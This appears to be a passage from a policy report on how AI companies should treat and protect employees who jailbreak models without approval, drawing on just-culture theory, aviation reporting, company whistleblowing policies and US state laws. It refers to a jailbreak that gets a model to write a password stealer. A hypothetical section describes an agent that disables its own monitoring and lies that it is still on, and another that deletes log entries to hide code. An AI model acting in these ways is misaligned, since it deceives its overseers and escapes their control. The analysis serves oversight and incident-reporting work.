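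None of these studies tests probing directly. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) mostly lists ordinary work, such as drafting documents, reviewing code and analysing data. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot wants help with the contract and isn't trying to make the chatbot fail. The 44% figure therefore doesn't measure how many staff have tried a jailbreak, but it is a good reason to doubt that a ban on jailbreaking stops everyone from doing it. A future survey could fill the gap by asking employees whether they have ever tried to make their employer's AI break its rules and whether they told anyone.

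### Just culture and Reason's tests

If threats work mainly on malicious people, an employer needs a way to tell who they are. The psychologist James Reason offered one for industries such as aviation. His *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) argues for a just culture, which excuses honest mistakes but holds people to account for recklessness and malice. He thought a complete amnesty would be a mistake because workers would not find it credible. He estimated, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

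Reason set out a series of questions for judging an unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, it was probably sabotage or another crime.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, the person is highly culpable, though less so if the drug was for a medical condition.
3. Did the person knowingly break safe procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may have been reckless. If they were not, most of the fault lies with the system.
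4. Would someone else with similar training and experience probably have done the same thing? Reason took this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, blame is inappropriate. If it is no, investigators should look for poor training or selection before they consider negligence.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, the person may need training or a different job, but the latest error can still be blameless.

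Recklessness here means deliberately taking a foreseeable and unjustified risk. An interview published by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes it from "at-risk" behaviour, in which people cut a corner after convincing themselves that it is safe. For example, a nurse who skips hand-washing when short of time is engaging in at-risk behaviour, whereas a drunk driver is reckless. The interview supports punishing recklessness, which it describes as rare in health care.

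### Judging an engineer who probes without approval

Reason wrote these questions for acts that had contributed to an accident or a serious near miss, so they need some adjustment for a test in which nothing went wrong. Read literally, the first question would group the reporting engineer with the saboteurs, because she meant to type her prompt and wanted to see whether the model would write the password stealer. For probing, the question has to be whether she intended harm.

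The answer to the third question depends as much on her employer as on her. If the only relevant rule is an old ban on bypassing the security of a "host, network or account", she could not have known whether it covered a jailbreak, and the company should fix the rule. If she ignored a clear policy and an easy way to get approval, she may have been reckless, depending on the risk she took. That risk is far greater if an agent runs the code on a company server.

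The substitution test works well for momentary curiosity that many engineers would share. It is less reliable in a team where everybody jailbreaks the model for fun, because each member would pass even if the habit were dangerous. If it is dangerous, the company has to address it with the whole team.

Reason left the choice of penalties to each organisation. A reasonable employer might respond like this:

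| What the engineer did | Reason's category | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Tried the novel-scene trick in a chat, with no clear rule | Violation caused by the system | Thank her and write a rule |
| Did the same despite a clear rule and quick approvals | Possibly reckless, at low risk | A warning |
| Let an agent run the code on a company server, despite a clear rule | Probably reckless | Formal discipline, even if she reports it |
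| Started a less restricted model by accident from an old script | Blameless error | Fix the script |
| Took the code to steal passwords | Intended harm | Dismissal, and perhaps the police |

Reason meant investigators to judge each unsafe act separately. The silent engineer's test was no worse than his colleague's, but failing to report it was a second act. If a clear policy gave him one working day to report, he knowingly broke that policy.

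Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects that no set of questions can settle who deserves blame, because the answer depends on who describes the incident and how. For Dekker, the critical question is who gets to decide which conduct is blameworthy. At OpenAI, for example, the company decided, and the three researchers it dismissed dispute the decision.

Reason's partial answer is a "jury" of the person's peers. He also describes a structured method that the aircraft engineer David Marx designed for disciplinary review boards. Several US airlines used it for maintenance staff, with the backing of the Machinists Union. An AI company could put engineers from other teams on a similar board. The company would still choose the members, and engineers may go easy on one another, but an embarrassed manager could no longer decide the case alone.

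### Why most alarms point at honest testers

An alarm that flags employees before anyone has judged their motives will mostly flag honest people if few staff are malicious. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 employees probe a company's models in a year and five of them are malicious. An automated alarm that catches 80% of the malicious employees and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag four malicious people and about 50 honest ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

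Now suppose the company lets people register their tests beforehand, 400 of the honest testers do so, and investigators set their flags aside.

| | No registration | 400 honest testers registered |
|---|---|---|
| Honest staff whose flags investigators pursue | 495 | 95 |
| Honest staff flagged, on average | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| Malicious staff flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 30% |

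Registration doesn't make the alarm more accurate. Without registration, the company would have to cut the alarm's false-positive rate from 10% to about 2% to get the same result, which could be difficult when an honest test and a theft begin with the same prompt. Even when 30% of flags are correct, most of the people flagged are innocent, so the company should talk to them before suspending their accounts.

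A malicious insider can register too. If all five did, and investigators ignored every registered test, the company would catch none of them. Registration would then do harm by giving them an excuse.

Spot checks are part of the answer. If investigators examine a random quarter of the flags on registered tests, they read about 10 more cases, for a total of roughly 24 instead of 54. But a thief who registers a test still has only a 20% chance of being investigated (an 80% chance of setting off the alarm times a 25% chance that someone looks), compared with 80% if he had not registered.

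Limiting what a registration covers should help more. A registration can name one account, one model, a subject and an end date, and excuse only the alarms such a test would normally set off. The thief's registration would cover getting the model to write the password stealer, but at that point he looks just like an honest tester anyway. It would not cover copying the code to a personal drive or running it on a server, so alarms from either would go straight to the investigators.

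The scheme also depends on honest people registering. If the form took two minutes, 400 of them might fill it in. But if they had to wait as long as the new employee at the multinational waited for access, most would probably test without approval, and the share of correct flags would fall back towards 7%.

### Strict deterrence or leniency

The case for punishing all unapproved probing is serious. One stolen model could do more harm than hundreds of missed bug reports, and the company can't make the model secret again. Monitoring reduced theft in restaurants, and penalties seem to work best on malicious people. Honest staff lose little under a ban if they can get permission quickly. Reason adds that front-line workers usually know who habitually bends the rules, and that seeing those people go unpunished damages morale. In a field study by Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), one of the few on the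 list of 53 to use records of real behaviour, punishing rule-breakers also changed the behaviour of colleagues who had not been punished. The effect lasted throughout the three months of data, but the study had no control group.

More reports do not guarantee more safety either. Reason describes a Swedish study in which a new incident-reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from the workforce, but accidents did not fall significantly. In a follow-up study, injuries became 56% less severe after staff were trained to recognise critical incidents, but accidents were just as frequent.

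One argument for leniency is that a strict rule would punish many honest staff, who receive more than nine in ten flags in the invented example. Many of them will be skilled with computers and have firm views about right and wrong, and some studies found such people hard to deter or easy to antagonise. If they react as the nurses in the punitive units apparently did, the company will hear about fewer flaws. *Going beyond deterrence* argues that security efforts built mainly on deterrence and sanctions have yet to deal effectively with computer abuse by insiders. An occasional amnesty does not solve the problem if staff don't understand its terms. Marx complained that airlines had so many immunity schemes that an employee needed to be a lawyer to know whether it was safe to come forward.

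Leniency looks like the better default when a test stays inside the session and the employee promptly reports it to the safety team. The company loses little by excusing such tests, because it can still punish an employee who steals code for what he does with it. Strictness makes more sense where one careless test could cause lasting damage, as when an engineer copies a model's weights or lets an agent act freely on live systems. The evidence for treating these cases differently is thin, since it relies heavily on data from eight hospital units for reporting and from restaurants for theft.

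The hardest case is an engineer who ignores a clear rule, runs a low-risk test and reports it the same day. If the company dismisses her, the next engineer will keep quiet, but if it does nothing, engineers will soon stop following the rule. A small, predictable penalty, such as a month without access to test accounts, seems the best compromise. It would give her some reason to ask first next time, but much less reason to hide her findings than the threat of dismissal would.

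## How incidents should be reported: aviation, laboratory policies and state law

An engineer deciding whether to report an unapproved test needs to know who will read the report, how soon she must send it and whether the reader can punish her. American pilots have had fairly clear answers since the 1970s. Two AI companies and three US states now partly answer these questions, but almost all of their rules cover only the report, not the test itself.

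### How NASA collects reports from pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can report hazards and mistakes, including their own. The FAA decided that people would report more if someone other than the regulator handled the raw reports, so in August 1975 it signed an agreement for NASA to handle them. NASA calls its part the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

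The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure. Each form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the names. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter if something is unclear. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the account that could identify the reporter or other people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly sends the anonymized report to the FAA.

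The strip is a clever design because the pilot, not NASA, keeps the proof of who filed the report. The people who read the reports are also independent. According to NASA, they are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and none may have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

A pilot who files gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it to take action against anyone, except over a crime or an accident. But the FAA may hear about the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

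1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The ten-day rule allows a pilot to file after the FAA has noticed the violation. A pilot who learns over the radio that he has strayed into closed airspace can file that evening and still qualify. This is generous to someone who already knows he has been caught, but the FAA regards filing as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that will help to prevent later violations. The agency reports that nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality under NASA's management. That is good evidence that a regulator can respect the confidentiality of such reports for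 decades, though it doesn't show how many accidents the reports have prevented.

### Why a copy would not protect the engineer

A pilot who deliberately flies too low and reports it keeps his anonymity, unless he committed a crime or had an accident. But the waiver of penalties does not cover deliberate violations, so he can still lose his certificate if a witness complains.

Probing is deliberate by definition, but the FAA's circular does not define "inadvertent", so the reporting engineer might argue that she broke the rule by accident because she did not know that an old IT policy covered jailbreaks. She could not argue this once her employer had written a clear policy. A company that copied the waiver word for word would therefore protect engineers only while its rules were vague.

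Aviation has less need than AI companies to protect deliberate violations, because the danger of a violation such as flying under a bridge is already known. A jailbreak can reveal something the company did not know. An employer that wants this information needs a separate rule for good-faith tests.

Keeping reports anonymous is also harder at an AI company, because a useful report includes the exact prompt and the whole session, and the company's log connects every prompt to an account. If the safety team deletes an engineer's name but passes on her prompt, a security analyst can find her in the log in a minute. The company would have to forbid that search or promise, as the FAA does, not to use the report against her. She would probably value the promise more than the anonymity.

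An AI company also has no obvious equivalent of NASA. It could appoint an intake officer from outside both the security department and the engineer's chain of management, but that person would still work for the company. An outside body could collect reports from several developers and notice when the same trick works on all their models. ASRS already accepts copies of reports from organisations' internal systems, and NASA (2021) has presented on applying its reporting model to other fields. However, a transcript from an unreleased model, unlike a pilot's account of a missed turn, can contain trade secrets and a working attack. Developers would probably want to send summaries, from which the outside body would learn less.

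### What OpenAI and Anthropic staff can report

OpenAI first published its internal reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it on 12 January 2026 with the much longer *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The right-hand column follows the account of the December version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns.

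| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Who handles it | The Compliance team, with investigators for misconduct and specialists for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
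| Anonymous route | An "Integrity Line" that Compliance manages | A channel that uses software from NAVEX |

The Responsible Scaling Policy contains Anthropic's commitments on managing severe risks from its models, and the reporting policy covers only breaches of those commitments. The missing biological-weapons filters on the contractor platforms seem to qualify, but the novel-scene trick would qualify only if it revealed that Anthropic had broken a commitment. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published when AIWI wrote. The commitments also change over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, so an employee should note which version applied on the day of the suspected breach.

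Under Anthropic's reporting policy, an informal conversation does not by itself start an investigation. An engineer who tells her manager over coffee that a safeguard seems to be off may believe she has reported it, while the manager thinks they were only chatting. She should follow up through the formal channel and keep a copy, which would serve as her record in the way the stamped strip does for a pilot.

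OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach to safety concerns. It thinks people can often best raise them in ordinary meetings and research discussions. If that fails or makes them uncomfortable, staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then tracks the concern, consults specialists, and checks whether the right people have made a decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation.

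A review of this kind suits a good-faith disagreement about risk. It would also have helped Shane Jones at Microsoft, whose report no team would take responsibility for. It is less suitable if an engineer complains that the decision-makers ignored her evidence, because Compliance might establish only that they had seen it.

OpenAI has a fuller process for reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, and an investigator collects documents and interviews those involved. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. For some types of cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may follow up with that person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

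OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. An engineer who reports with such a belief is protected even if she turns out to be wrong about the danger or dislikes her manager, but someone who knowingly makes a false report is not.

The Integrity Line lets Compliance question anonymous reporters without learning who they are, and OpenAI promises that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This works well for an employee who reports a colleague's bribe, but it protects the reporting engineer less because her transcript would be traceable to her account.

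### Going outside the company

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to a government authority at any time without telling the company first, and its examples include Congress, the securities regulator and the California attorney general. It does not give staff the same freedom to report to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI made a similar allegation against the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that staff still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

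An appendix to the policy explains that EU law can also protect staff who go public, for example if the authorities took no appropriate action in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer in Dublin might therefore be legally protected for talking to a newspaper in circumstances where the policy would not protect a colleague in San Francisco.

Anthropic's policy matters less on this point because its main offices are in California, where state law does not allow developers of the most advanced models to stop certain safety staff from going to the attorney general or a federal authority.

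### Protection for the report but not for the test

OpenAI prohibits retaliation, which it defines as action taken against someone for using their rights under the policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns. As written, this definition does not cover a penalty for running a forbidden test. The policy's list of misconduct includes bypassing access controls, improper system access and intentional violations of company rules on testing AI. If the engineer reports that her trick works, Compliance could treat the flaw as a safety concern and her test as misconduct. The policy would also protect a colleague who saw her screen and reported her.

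AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy similarly mentions a section that treats raising noncompliance concerns within the company as legally protected, but no protection for a test that led to the concern. Anthropic's invitation to outsiders is somewhat clearer. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes security researchers who act in good faith, and its *Voluntary Commitments* page gives users a contact for reporting jailbreaks. Either company may have an internal testing policy that covers its staff, but employees can't rely on the published reporting policy for that coverage.

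### What outside reviewers made of the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI developer had published. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the changes can't all be attributed to them.

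AIWI still found important gaps. The policy states no way for employees to appeal an outcome and does not explain how independent Compliance is from the executives it may have to investigate. It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate in court, because American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will.

AIWI gave Anthropic credit for promising to monitor how well its channel works, which AIWI had not seen another leading developer do. But this was a first reaction to the publication, and AIWI had not yet assessed the quality of the underlying system.

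AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to see a lawyer before they report internally. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported inside their company first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The second figure is high mostly because internal reporting is common. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. An employer can also hardly retaliate against someone whose report it has never heard of. The advice makes sense for an accusation against senior management, but an engineer reporting a routine jailbreak would lose a day or two finding a lawyer and might miss her deadline.

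### Incident reports under three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A hospital that buys a chatbot has no duties under them. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The governor of New York signed the final amendments to the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

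| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
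| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Employees the act protects | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None | The same as California |

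A critical safety incident can take four forms. Someone may access, alter or copy out a model's weights without authorisation, causing death or injury. The developer may lose control of a model, with the same result. A "catastrophic risk" may cause actual harm. Such a risk involves a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping to make a weapon. Finally, a model may deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

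These thresholds are very high. None of the laws would require a developer to report the novel-scene trick, Salesforce's gender bias or Microsoft's violent images. Even an employee's theft of a model's weights and their sale to a competitor would not count as the first kind of incident if nobody was hurt. Most of what employees find by probing will therefore never be reported to a state office, and only the company's own procedure will apply.

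### Which employees the laws protect

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester probably qualifies, but the reporting engineer may not if she builds billing software and tried the trick out of curiosity. The employee provisions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, define an incident slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do, to include stolen weights that cause only property damage. So a person whose job is to guard the weights against commercial theft can be covered, even though the theft itself might not be reportable.

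A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and share reports with directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing, but said OpenAI may do both in practice. Other employees in California can report violations under the state's general whistleblower law.

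If a covered employee sues, she must first show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That standard is demanding, but if she ran an unapproved test, the employer can argue that it dismissed her for the jailbreak and would have done so even if she had reported nothing. The argument would be weak if the company had thanked other engineers for similar tests, and much stronger if it had always enforced a clear rule against them.

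Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects the same group of staff but does not let them sue under the act itself. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting violations in good faith, which may give staff another way to sue. New York's act has no section on employees, so staff there have to rely on whatever other laws apply, which the act leaves intact.

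### When a model deceives its developer during a test

The fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, matters most for probing. All three laws count it only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since researchers often try to get a model to deceive them, and a state office would learn little from a report each time they succeed.

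None of the laws defines "evaluation" or specifies whether one needs approval. Suppose the engineer suspects that an internal agent would switch off its own monitoring. Without asking for approval, she gives it a task it can't complete while the monitoring is on and leaves it able to change the monitoring settings. The agent turns the monitoring off and tells her it is still on.

Her employer could argue that the exception applies, because she designed the situation to produce this behaviour and the law does not require approval. A regulator could answer that an evaluation is an organised exercise and that one person's improvised prompt doesn't count. The employer's reading seems closer to the exception's wording, which depends on the purpose of the test. But it would let a developer relabel any embarrassing episode as a test afterwards, much as Uber relabelled a theft as research. A dated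 plan would settle most such arguments, which is another reason for staff to register their tests.

Now suppose she tries only the novel-scene trick, and the agent deletes part of the log to hide the code it has written. The exception does not seem to apply, because she designed the test to elicit malware, not deception. Full approval would not change this. Approval matters to her employer, but the exception in these laws depends on what the test was meant to elicit.

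Either event would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. One deleted log entry probably wouldn't, but an agent that could reliably escape monitoring might. This part of the definition also requires deception. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in Claude's break-ins during security evaluations, so on that finding this part would not cover them.

The laws do not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so it is unclear when the deadlines start. If the engineer sees the agent disable its monitoring at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a one-working-day rule would let her wait to report it until 5 p.m. on Monday, exactly 72 hours later. If a court decided that the company knew when she did, the New York and Illinois deadlines would expire as her report arrived. A ten-day limit like aviation's would be far too long in those states, and would leave a developer in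 California only five days to investigate and file. One working day is reasonable for an ordinary jailbreak, but staff should immediately phone in anything that might be a critical safety incident.

### A scheme for four kinds of event

An employer could combine these parts into one procedure. Employees would send all reports to one intake officer, so that nobody has to classify an event before reporting it. The officer would issue a timestamped receipt and pass the report to whoever should deal with it.

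| Event | Who deals with it | Deadline | Protection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned finding: the tester gets the model to write a password stealer | Safety team | The date in the test plan | Full, within the approved scope | The company fixes the flaw and credits the tester |
| Unsanctioned finding, reported promptly: the engineer does the same in a chat | Safety team, with her name removed | One working day | No dismissal or lawsuit if she stayed inside the session, used no real data and stopped when the trick worked | Thanks if the rule was unclear. If it was clear, a recorded breach and a month without test accounts |
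| Near miss: an old script starts an agent without its safeguards, and someone stops it in time | The system's owner, with names removed | One working day after noticing | No discipline unless someone was reckless | The company fixes the script and tells other teams |
| Actual misuse: the thief copies the code to steal passwords | Security and legal departments, with names | At once, for anyone who notices | None for the thief, but full protection for whoever reports him in good faith | Investigation, probably dismissal, perhaps the police |

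A lawyer would also check every report against the state definitions. None of these deadlines or conditions could limit an employee's right to go to a regulator.

Some parts of this scheme have a long record elsewhere, while others are proposals that would need a trial:

| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| A reader who does not enforce the rules | Precedent in ASRS, though NASA is a separate agency and the intake officer is not |
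| Removing names and issuing a dated receipt | Precedent in ASRS |
| No penalty for an honest slip reported on time | Precedent in ASRS |
| Passing on crimes with the names attached | Precedent in ASRS |
| Protection for reporting in good faith | Precedent in OpenAI's policy and, for some staff, in state law |
| Protection for a good-faith test | Precedent for outside researchers, in safe harbours. Extending it to staff is a proposal |
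| One working day to report, and at once for possible critical incidents | Proposal |
| A ban on searching the log to identify someone who has reported | Proposal, by analogy with the FAA's promise |
| A month without test accounts | Proposal |

The second row of the scheme depends most on proposals. Suppose the engineer tries her prompt at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday and reports it at 10 the next morning. The intake officer sends her a receipt, removes her name and gives the prompt to the safety team, which repeats the test. On Wednesday afternoon an automated alarm flags her session. The security team would ask the officer whether anyone had reported that session and, on learning that someone had, would look only for signs that the code had left it. She would keep her protection even if the alarm had gone off an hour before she reported the test, because otherwise her protection would depend on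 how fast the security team worked.

If an engineer broke a clear rule, she would be only partly anonymous, because the intake officer would have to use her name to record the breach and suspend her test accounts. The record would also make it possible to limit repeat breaches. The FAA's five-year condition is too long for companies where people change jobs so often. A limit of one protected breach of a clear rule per year would stop an engineer from repeatedly breaking rules for fun and accepting the penalty each time.

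The silent engineer fits none of the rows until he reports. A pilot who misses the FAA's ten-day deadline loses the waiver, and the same strictness about deadlines would give the engineer nothing if he came forward after a week. An AI company might do better to withdraw the guarantee but count a late report in his favour, because it still wants to learn about the trick. If the thief reports quickly as cover, the scheme excuses only the prompt he typed.

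Some events belong in two rows. If the engineer lets an agent run the password stealer on a company server and a firewall blocks it, the event is both an unsanctioned finding and a near miss. She loses the guarantee because she went outside the session, and a panel of her peers should decide whether she was reckless. The panel should still give her some credit for reporting the event, or the next person will blame the firewall alert on a glitch instead of reporting what happened.

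The table leaves out harmful accidents that involved no test and no bad intent. Examples are the hospital clerk who saw another patient's diagnosis and the employee whose agents led to the deleted jobs at Anthropic. ASRS leaves accidents to other investigators, who receive the names, and a hospital should do much the same. The clerk deserves the same freedom from discipline as someone who reports a near miss, but the hospital has to keep her name on the report so it can ask her whose record she saw.
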